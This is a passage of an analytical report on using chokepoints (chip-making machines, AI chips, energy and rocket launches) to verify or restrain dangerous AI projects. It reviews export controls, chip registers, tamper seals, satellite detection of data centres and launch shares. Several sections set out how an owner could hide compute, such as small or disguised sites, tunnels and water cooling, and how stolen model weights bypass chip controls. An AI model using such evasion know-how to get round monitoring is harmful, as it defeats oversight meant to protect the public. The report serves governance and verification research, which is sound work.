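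Until then, Chinese plants can use DUV machines and expose each layer several times. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it has produced chips that the industry classes as 7-nanometre. China has also started making its own advanced DUV machines, with planned output of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML expects to ship about 130 comparable machines in 2026, and the Chinese ones still need some critical parts from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

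Holders can detect this bypass with little need for spying. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that a senior Huawei executive told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV machines. But holders have no way to stop China from developing them. They can withhold parts and maintenance, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from servicing machines that leading Chinese chipmakers already own. A House committee approved the bill in April 2026, but it was still a proposal in October. ASML's finance chief argues that it would push China to build its own tools. He has sales to protect, but dependence on Britain's telegraph cables and China's rare earths also pushed customers to develop alternatives.

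### American export controls as a field test

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, after earlier rules on chipmaking equipment and particular companies. It tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and later that year it partly relaxed them. The controls test whether the holder of a scarce input can deny it to a determined outsider, but not whether the holder would restrain itself, because their aim is to preserve an American lead.

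Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use the H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. Epoch estimated about 530,000 from chips that went missing from legitimate trade and about 700,000 from the resale market inside China. The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about unseen trade. The true total would be much lower if investigators catch 80 per cent of smuggling than if they catch 10 per cent, and Epoch considers both possible. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000.

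Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, a practice American rules generally allow.

China's own production is much smaller than America's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia sells the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most optimistic end of the range. Much of Huawei's output still depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, it might stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

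SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese processor production. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two views are compatible if memory is the main constraint. But that constraint is weakening quickly, with Epoch expecting Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, the lower performance of Huawei's chips, due partly to the lack of EUV, will begin to matter more.

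The evidence suggests that controls work better on machines than on chips. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tonnes and needs help from its maker, ASML, to run. ASML builds about 70 a year and can account for each one. Factories make AI chips by the million, and many pass through several companies before anyone uses them. China obtained hundreds of thousands of chips but had to start building its own EUV machine.

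The holders have also changed their policies. American regulators now let Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, on condition that they use it inside China. But Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Together, the two rules permit almost no sales, and Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. China's government is now helping to keep American chips out, to create demand for Chinese ones. Epoch's overview of 18 November 2026 lists the partial relaxation of 2025 as the latest change to the American chip rules.

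Relaxing the rules could undo much of their effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Such sales would resemble the advance consents for plutonium.

Whether the controls have worked depends on what they were for. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That gap is a large advantage in a race, but it would not have kept China from taking a particular step.

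An American order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that reached 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days, assuming that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, enough on paper for nearly 70 such runs at once. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) rates one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the run in about five weeks if the centre's chips performed as well in practice as they do on paper.

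### From control of chips to control of AI projects

Holders who want restraint need to know where chips go and what people do with them. Tracking could start at the few plants that make AI chips, which would enter each chip in a register. Every later owner would have to report where it was. The register would soon cover most AI compute. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued for two years after the register began, chips made earlier would provide only about 16 per cent of the world's AI compute (1/2.5²).

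But even a small gap in the register would matter. According to Epoch, the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the register missed 1 per cent of them, that would be 220,000, enough for seven runs of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement that halted chip production would also prevent new chips from reducing the old ones' share of the total.

Inspectors could then visit data centres and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Cameras and guarded exits could show that nobody removed chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because they expect developers to get better at training one model across many small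 sites. Satellites and power records, which are more useful against large sites, would help to check what owners declare.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only its own secret key can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer unless someone extracts the key and has another device reply in its place. H100s already contain such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys would withstand a determined government.

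Because a chip's location does not reveal its use, many of the proposals try to separate training from inference, the running of a finished model. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, whereas the text that a finished model sends to a user takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run finished models for users, but they could not easily be used together to train a large model. The limit would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

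Inspectors could also check a developer's account of what its chips did. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If the result matches the later copy, the chips probably did what the developer claimed. The check has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, because it uses the model itself, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets.

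The last step is to add up the chips' computing time. A data centre with 30,000 chips has three million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 150,000 are unexplained, about a twentieth of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Twenty such centres working together would therefore have enough unexplained time for the whole run.

Finally, the chip itself could enforce a limit. It might need a licence that expires after a certain time or number of operations, and a regulator would renew it only if the owner had followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case and can monitor or restrict what it does. Opening the case would destroy the chip. Holders could then stop an outsider from using chips it already has, which they could never do with uranium. Whoever issued the licences would also have great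 power over everyone else's computers.

### What is ready and what is not

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to prepare. They assumed that governments would spend billions of dollars trying to get around each one.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
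| Joint monitoring of data-centre exits | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Seals that reveal tampering | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips suited only to inference | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Secure processors that monitor or limit use | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Most of the mechanisms closest to ready need physical access, so a government would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The less intrusive ones need years of engineering, so a government in a hurry would have to accept more intrusion.

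Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group based at Oxford, similarly judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. To make the problem harder, they assumed that developers could train models across many sites and would need less and less compute. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on weapons that use AI, because few armed forces would let a rival examine theirs.

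Harack and colleagues distinguish four kinds of verification: what a state can learn alone (for example, from satellites), functions inside AI chips, separate devices elsewhere in the data centre, and information from people who work there. They doubt that rivals would trust new functions inside chips, since nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Separate devices can be simpler, and older factories can make them under joint supervision. They think some could be ready after several months of concentrated work. One such device would record a fingerprint of all the data passing between chips. A jointly run data centre could later check the data against this fingerprint without showing either side the contents.

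Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, divide the same ground into six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

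Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). But violators will probably be able to circumvent the first three until engineers solve a long list of problems. On the same assumptions, the other three alone would miss one violation in eight. Those three may well fail together, since a government that can keep its staff from talking to inspectors can probably keep them from talking to spies. The analysis also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

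### Falling compute requirements

Dangerous projects may not stay that large, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, after five years it will have fallen by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10²³ operations. If it falls sixfold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of 7,776, to about 1.3 × 10²².

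| | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | About 29,000 |
| After five years at threefold a year | 4 × 10²³ | About 120 |
| After five years at sixfold a year | 1.3 × 10²² | About 4 |

A government might find 29,000 chips by their power use or by gaps in a register. It would have much more trouble finding 120, which would fit in a few racks, and almost no hope of finding four. The performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in five years, so a dozen newer chips could do the work of the 120.

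Nobody knows these rates well. In 2024 Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold reduction each year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, a 14-month halving time cuts the requirement about 20-fold, and a 5-month halving time cuts it about 4,000-fold. Both rates fit the historical data, and future rates could fall outside this range.

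The average may also mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important improvements don't help large and small training runs equally, so a rate measured on the largest models may be wrong for somebody with 120 chips. The rates also describe how much compute developers need to match an ability that already exists, and if nobody has built the dangerous system yet, nobody knows how much compute it needs.

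Holders could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller and more ordinary users. They could also try to slow the research. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on advanced AI research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, five years at one-tenth speed would bring only half a year's gain. At the threefold rate, the requirement would fall to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would still take nearly 17,000 H100s.

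Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Scher reports a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two recent models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He suggests watching people instead, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the relevant skills. He lists 28 ways to do this, from rewards for informers to auditors inside AI companies. Several would intrude into people's working lives, which a chokepoint was supposed to avoid. These measures would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research.

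### How far chips resemble uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, exists largely as software and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that people can learn from the comparison even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it is useful to find out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't show whether controlling an input would work.

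Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, since from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. But this difference matters less than it might seem, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and moderate shielding can hide it. Nuclear safeguards work mainly as an audit, and inspectors could audit chips too. Chips would be easier to audit in some ways, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while a uranium plant always loses a little material in its pipes.

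Chips also have far more permitted uses than enriched uranium. A hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory may all buy the same chip. Holders can respond by checking what chips do instead of deciding who may have them, but this part of verification needs the most work. They might limit the rules to specialized data-centre chips and exempt ordinary computers. Harack and colleagues point out that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable, so the rules would have to limit those too.

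A long pause would remove one reason for thinking that stocks of chips matter less than stocks of plutonium, which is that chips go out of date. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, whereas Epoch found that developers typically stop using a chip for their most advanced models about four years after its release. This seems to help the controls, because an outsider that can't buy new chips falls behind as others move ahead. During a pause, however, the most advanced models would stay where they were, and an old chip would do as many operations as before until it broke. Those operations would also achieve more as the amount of computation needed for a given capability fell.

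The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied almost for free. Each additional bomb needs as much fissile material as the first. A trained model is a file of parameters, called weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. About 13 H100s have enough memory to run one copy, although training the original might have taken 29,000 of them for 100 days. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, therefore avoids nearly all the work that chip controls are meant to make difficult.

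Holders could partly reduce the danger from stolen models in two ways. First, they could keep the weights of dangerous models inside guarded data centres with slow connections to the outside. If a connection carried only one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days, which might be long enough for someone to notice. Second, they could use chip controls to limit how widely an outsider used a stolen model, since running millions of copies would still take a great many chips. Neither measure helps once someone has a copy and needs to run it only a few times. To prevent an irreversible step that requires only a single copy, holders would have to stop anyone from training the model at all, or guard its weights without one failure for as long as the danger lasted.

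## Large energy installations

Of the inputs that holders could try to control, energy may remain essential the longest, because it has no substitute. Engineers can design a motor without dysprosium, and researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less compute, but every computation and factory process takes some energy. Even someone who steals a trained model needs electricity to run it. An outsider who is denied energy can only find another source or manage with less.

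It is also hard to use a large amount of energy unnoticed, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. This is true of data centres and most factories. Aluminium smelters are a partial exception, since a little under half of their electricity stays in the metal as chemical energy.

### How little energy a computer needs

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit leaves the computer in the same state whether the bit was a 0 or a 1, so erasure halves the number of states the computer could be in. The laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the computer loses, so the computer must release heat into them. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins (about 27°C), the limit is 2.9 ×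 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than this. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per sixteen-bit operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that multiplying two four-bit numbers takes at least 30 transistor switches, and that this number grows with the square of the number of bits. A sixteen-bit multiplication would then take about 480 switches. If each switch erased one bit, the limit for the whole operation would be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times as much.

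Chips of the present kind cannot close most of that gap. A transistor that stored a bit with the minimum energy would make constant errors, and a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Charging the wires between transistors probably takes more energy than the transistors themselves. Given both, Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips have already made some of that gain. At the recent pace, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. If holders fixed a limit on power at the start of a long pause, the same limit would therefore allow far more computation by the end.

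Even Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around it is to do computations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, on circuits that recover their energy instead of losing it as heat. Such computations have no known minimum energy, but the circuits are still experimental.

### Finding large sites

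A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Spread over a square kilometre, it is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunlight. Ground at 27°C would have to warm to about 127°C to shed this extra heat by radiation alone. Real sites stay much cooler because fans and cooling towers pass the heat to the air, but they may still stand out in infrared images. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly.

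In practice, researchers rely more on equipment they can see. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff usually start with a news report or company announcement that gives a rough location. They then search satellite images for a building with cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and ordinary factories lack. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and hence how much power its computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Permits also help because diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies normally have to tell local authorities how many they plan to install.

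By these methods, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon built it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The next largest are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 per cent. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

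Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. The rest may be missing only because the researchers concentrate on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use roughly 100 megawatts or more. About 80 per cent of their power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but they have made larger mistakes. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for the Fairwater site, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

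Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Images from August 2025 showed part of the main building's foundations still exposed. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for only 15. The company removed the extra turbines after residents complained.

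Exhaust can reveal a power plant too. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used a satellite instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times what they expected from its permit for cleaner, permanent turbines. They could not have detected the plant if its emissions had been at the permitted level, so an operator that cleans its exhaust or takes its power from the grid would avoid detection by this method.

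Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a test in which software examined satellite images of known data centres. The software recognized every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A 10-megawatt site usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might be able to hide a site of 10 to 100 megawatts.

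Such an owner could disguise the site as another business that uses steady power. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts. The owner could also build underground, or release the heat into water. A gigawatt of heat would warm a river flowing at 240 cubic metres a second by only 1°C. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than a tunnel or a disguised factory, mainly because the hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs.

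Investigators would have evidence besides images. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply specialized data-centre parts, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes monitoring electricity use, using grid data obtained by spies if necessary.

Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build. If governments spot a two-year project by satellite after six months and need another year to stop it, they have six months to spare. But xAI (now SpaceXAI) said it got its first Colossus site running in 122 days by using a disused appliance factory. Governments that needed a year to respond would have been too late even if they had known about the project from the first day.

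### Who could withhold power

A data centre uses electricity continuously and can store very little, so cutting off its supply works at once. A one-gigawatt site would need to store 2.4 terawatt-hours to run for 100 days without supply, more than all the world's grid batteries could hold. Electricity suppliers therefore have an advantage over suppliers of uranium or chips, whose customers may already have stockpiled enough. They lose this advantage if an outsider generates its own electricity, but the outsider then needs equipment and perhaps fuel. The table gives rough figures for these in the mid-2020s.

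| Input | Main suppliers | Typical wait | Ways round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them | 3 to 7 years | Smaller turbines and piston engines |
| Large transformers | Dozens of manufacturers in Asia, Europe and North America | 2 to 4 years | Existing substations, or several smaller units |
| Solar panels | China has over 80 per cent of capacity at every stage of production | Weeks to months | Panels already in use |
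| Reactor fuel | Four groups do nearly all enrichment, with about 40 per cent of capacity in Russia | 1 to 2 years, plus 5 to 10 or more for a new reactor | Stored fuel, or a national enrichment plant |

The long waits for turbines and transformers come mainly from a surge in orders, so they overstate how long it would take to bypass controls. A rich buyer can get around the queue quickly. When the permanent turbines for Colossus 2 were late, the company brought in temporary ones on trailers. According to Gauld and colleagues, it started doing so in late 2025 and had 69 turbines on the site by August 2026, totalling about 1,770 megawatts. Refusing to sell the largest turbines would not have stopped the project. Gas is easier to withhold, since generating a gigawatt with simple-cycle turbines takes around six million cubic metres a day, but many countries produce their own.

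Reactor fuel is the most tightly controlled input in the table, because its suppliers already apply nuclear safeguards. A reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and the fuel is so compact that its owner can store several years' supply in one building.

Solar power is the hardest to deny. China could refuse to sell panels, but panels already in use need no fuel and last 25 years or more. The world's panels produced about 2,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of some 230 gigawatts. Supplying a constant gigawatt would take batteries for the night and four or five gigawatts of panels, less than 1 per cent of the panels the world installs in a year. In one place, the panels would cover perhaps 100 square kilometres and be visible from space, but they would look like an ordinary solar farm. The owner could also spread them over many smaller sites, each needing little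 or no power from the grid.

Developers of most large sites still want a grid connection, and whoever grants it can delay the project. By the end of 2025, large customers in Texas had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the grid's record demand. In 2026 the state paused data-centre connections. It could do this without its neighbours' agreement because most of Texas has its own grid, with few links to theirs. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off most new customers of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. A government that wanted restraint could use similar powers to hold up many projects at once, without needing to know what each would compute.

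However, a pause on grid connections does not stop data centres that generate their own power. From about 2021, Ireland's grid operator accepted hardly any new data centres around Dublin, and several developers arranged to burn natural gas on site instead. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses, of several gigawatts each, plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. A regulator would have to control permission to generate power as well as permission to connect to the grid.

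The more serious limitation is that each government controls its own grid. Texas can refuse to connect a company to its grid, but the United States has no such power over China's. Energy controls between great powers would therefore work more like an arms-control treaty than a refusal to sell. Each government would restrain its own companies, and the others would check compliance with satellites and inspections.

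A rival could also use force. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that large data centres are hard to conceal and depend on exposed equipment. Losing cooling, transformers or generators can shut down a whole cluster. Attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf damaged the buildings, interrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Force can stop a site that suppliers are unable to cut off, but it may also lead the owner to build the next one underground, as in Iran.

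### What a limit on power would restrain

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million of them. Human-level thought evidently does not require a large installation, and limiting electricity might restrict how many capable AI systems run without preventing any one of them from running.

Today's AI uses much more power than a brain. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 13 H100s to run. Each H100 in a large cluster accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including servers and network, according to Teague and colleagues' figures, so one copy of the model takes about 20 kilowatts. If chips became 200 times as efficient, a copy would take about 100 watts.

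| Power available | Human brains (20 watts) | Model copies today (20 kilowatts) | Model copies at 200 times the efficiency (100 watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 50 million | 50,000 | 10 million |
| 10 megawatts | 500,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 20 kilowatts | 1,000 | 1 | 200 |

A million copies of an AI system working as researchers would need 20 gigawatts on H100s, about twenty times the power available for computing at New Carlisle. A strict limit could therefore slow the rapid technological progress that Forethought expects from automated research. It would do much less against a step that needs only one very capable system.

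Training takes more energy than running a model, but an outsider can draw less power by spreading the training over a longer time. A run of 10²⁶ operations, on 29,000 H100s for 100 days, would use about 100 gigawatt-hours. The same run would take about 14 months at 10 megawatts, which is near the limit of what satellites can detect, and 12 years at one megawatt. But if the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, an outsider that waited two years before starting could then finish at one megawatt in 16 months.

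Nobody knows how far the energy needed for training could fall. A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly 30,000 times less than that training run used. The comparison favors the brain, which starts with the results of a very long evolution. Even so, it gives holders little reason to assume that training will always need a large site.

After human-level AI, only projects involving great numbers or great masses would still need unmistakably large amounts of power, such as running billions of AI systems, expanding heavy industry many times over, or launching interstellar probes at high speed. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase on the ground would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the initial warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and everyone would notice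 it. But designing a pathogen or a better chip might take only a few kilowatts, and a solar industry that could build more of itself would attract attention only after it had grown.

### Data centres in orbit

An outsider might escape controls on the ground by putting its computers in space, where sunlight is almost constant and no grid operator can refuse a connection. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered computing satellites with optical links, and Jeff Bezos's idea of gigawatt-scale data centres in orbit. It reports that costs in orbit could approach those on Earth by the mid-2030s, "at least on paper".

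A gigawatt data centre in orbit would be easy to see if it were a single structure. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so solar panels that convert a quarter of it would need an area of about three square kilometres to produce a gigawatt. With no air or water to carry the heat away, the satellite would have to radiate it. A panel at 27°C radiates at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so the radiators would add more than one square kilometre. The International Space Station is only about 110 metres across, and people can see it without a telescope. An owner could instead use thousands of small satellites, which would be just as easy to count but harder to tell from communications satellites.

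The main difficulty with orbital data centers would be launching them. If the panels, radiators and computers together weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes and take 200 flights of a rocket that carried 100 tonnes. Replacing failed or outdated chips would take more flights. An outsider without such rockets would depend on a launch company instead of a grid, and the company could inspect or refuse the cargo. A state or company with its own rockets would avoid that dependence.

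## Heavy launch capacity

Orbital data centres, self-replicating probes, asteroid mines and permanent claims on the Sun's energy would all start with a launch from Earth. Whoever controlled which cargoes leave the planet might therefore be able to delay most irreversible steps in space, though not the building of a superintelligence on the ground.

### Why a launch is hard to hide

A spacecraft in low orbit moves at nearly 8 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance slow a rocket on the way up, so it needs enough propellant to gain about 9.4. It also has to lift the propellant it will burn later, which makes the requirement grow exponentially:

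mass with full tanks ÷ mass with empty tanks = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres a second, a rocket's lift-off mass must be e^(9.4/3.5), or about 15, times its mass without propellant. Propellant therefore makes up 93 per cent of the rocket, leaving 7 per cent for engines, tanks and cargo. Dropping empty stages helps somewhat, but cargo is still a tiny part of the lift-off mass. The Long March 10B weighs about 760 tonnes at lift-off and carries 16 tonnes to low orbit in its reusable form, according to Xinhua's *China achieves first-ever controlled rocket recovery in Long March-10B maiden flight* (2026). Leaving Earth altogether takes about 1.4 times orbital speed, which reduces the cargo further.

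Anyone who wants to launch tens of tonnes needs an enormous rocket, factories, test stands and a launch pad. Missile-warning satellites can detect the exhaust soon after ignition. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a study of how one party might keep others on Earth, describes launch sites as very hard to conceal and easy to sabotage.

Holders who wanted to stop a cargo would have to inspect it on the pad or prevent the owner from developing the rocket, because a rocket reaches orbit about ten minutes after lift-off, which is too soon for them to respond. Development is slow enough to give them a chance to intervene. Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, took a decade to reach orbit, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). If an outsider also needs ten years, and the holders notice its engine tests after four and need two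 more to respond, their response margin is four years.

### Who launches the most

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* counts 325 launches in 2025. SpaceX made 165 of them and CASC, China's main state-owned rocket builder, made 68. SpaceX's share of the mass launched was much larger, at 82 per cent (2,225 of 2,712 tonnes). Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), which uses a catalogue by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, puts that share at 81 per cent. Its figures imply about 77 per cent for 2026 up to 14 November. The shares for China and Russia below come from McDowell's own totals, published in Aviation Week for 2025 and in *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages for 2026 up to late September.

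| Supplier | Share of mass, 2025 | Share of mass, 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 81 to 82 per cent | About 77 per cent |
| China | About 10 per cent | About 10 per cent |
| Russia | About 2 per cent | About 3 per cent |
| Everyone else | About 6 per cent | About 10 per cent |

These counts use slightly different methods, and many of the 2026 masses are early estimates. But the main reason for caution is that SpaceX is its own largest customer. By Kadoa's figures, its Starlink communications satellites made up 68 per cent of the mass launched worldwide in 2025. SpaceX carried only about 41 per cent of the remaining 909 tonnes, so other customers depend on it much less than its total share suggests.

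Starship could increase that dependence. It first reached orbit in September 2026, 18 years after SpaceX's first small rocket did, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026). On 13 November it released 26 Starlink satellites, and the next day SpaceX caught the returning upper stage with its launch tower's arms, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). The booster missed the tower and exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. Forethought gives Starship's capacity as 100 to 150 tonnes. Starship would have to refuel in orbit to take heavy cargo to the Moon, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

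China has nothing comparable in service, but it is catching up in reusable rockets. On 10 July 2026 it recovered a first stage for the first time, catching the Long March 10B's booster in a net at sea. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015. In August the private company LandSpace landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 rocket on legs, and all nine engines have since passed tests for another flight, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. The larger Long March 10, which China is building to take astronauts to the Moon, had still not flown in late November (Global Times' *China to conduct key tests for crewed moon landing*). China plans a rocket of Starship's class, the Long March 9, for the 2030s.

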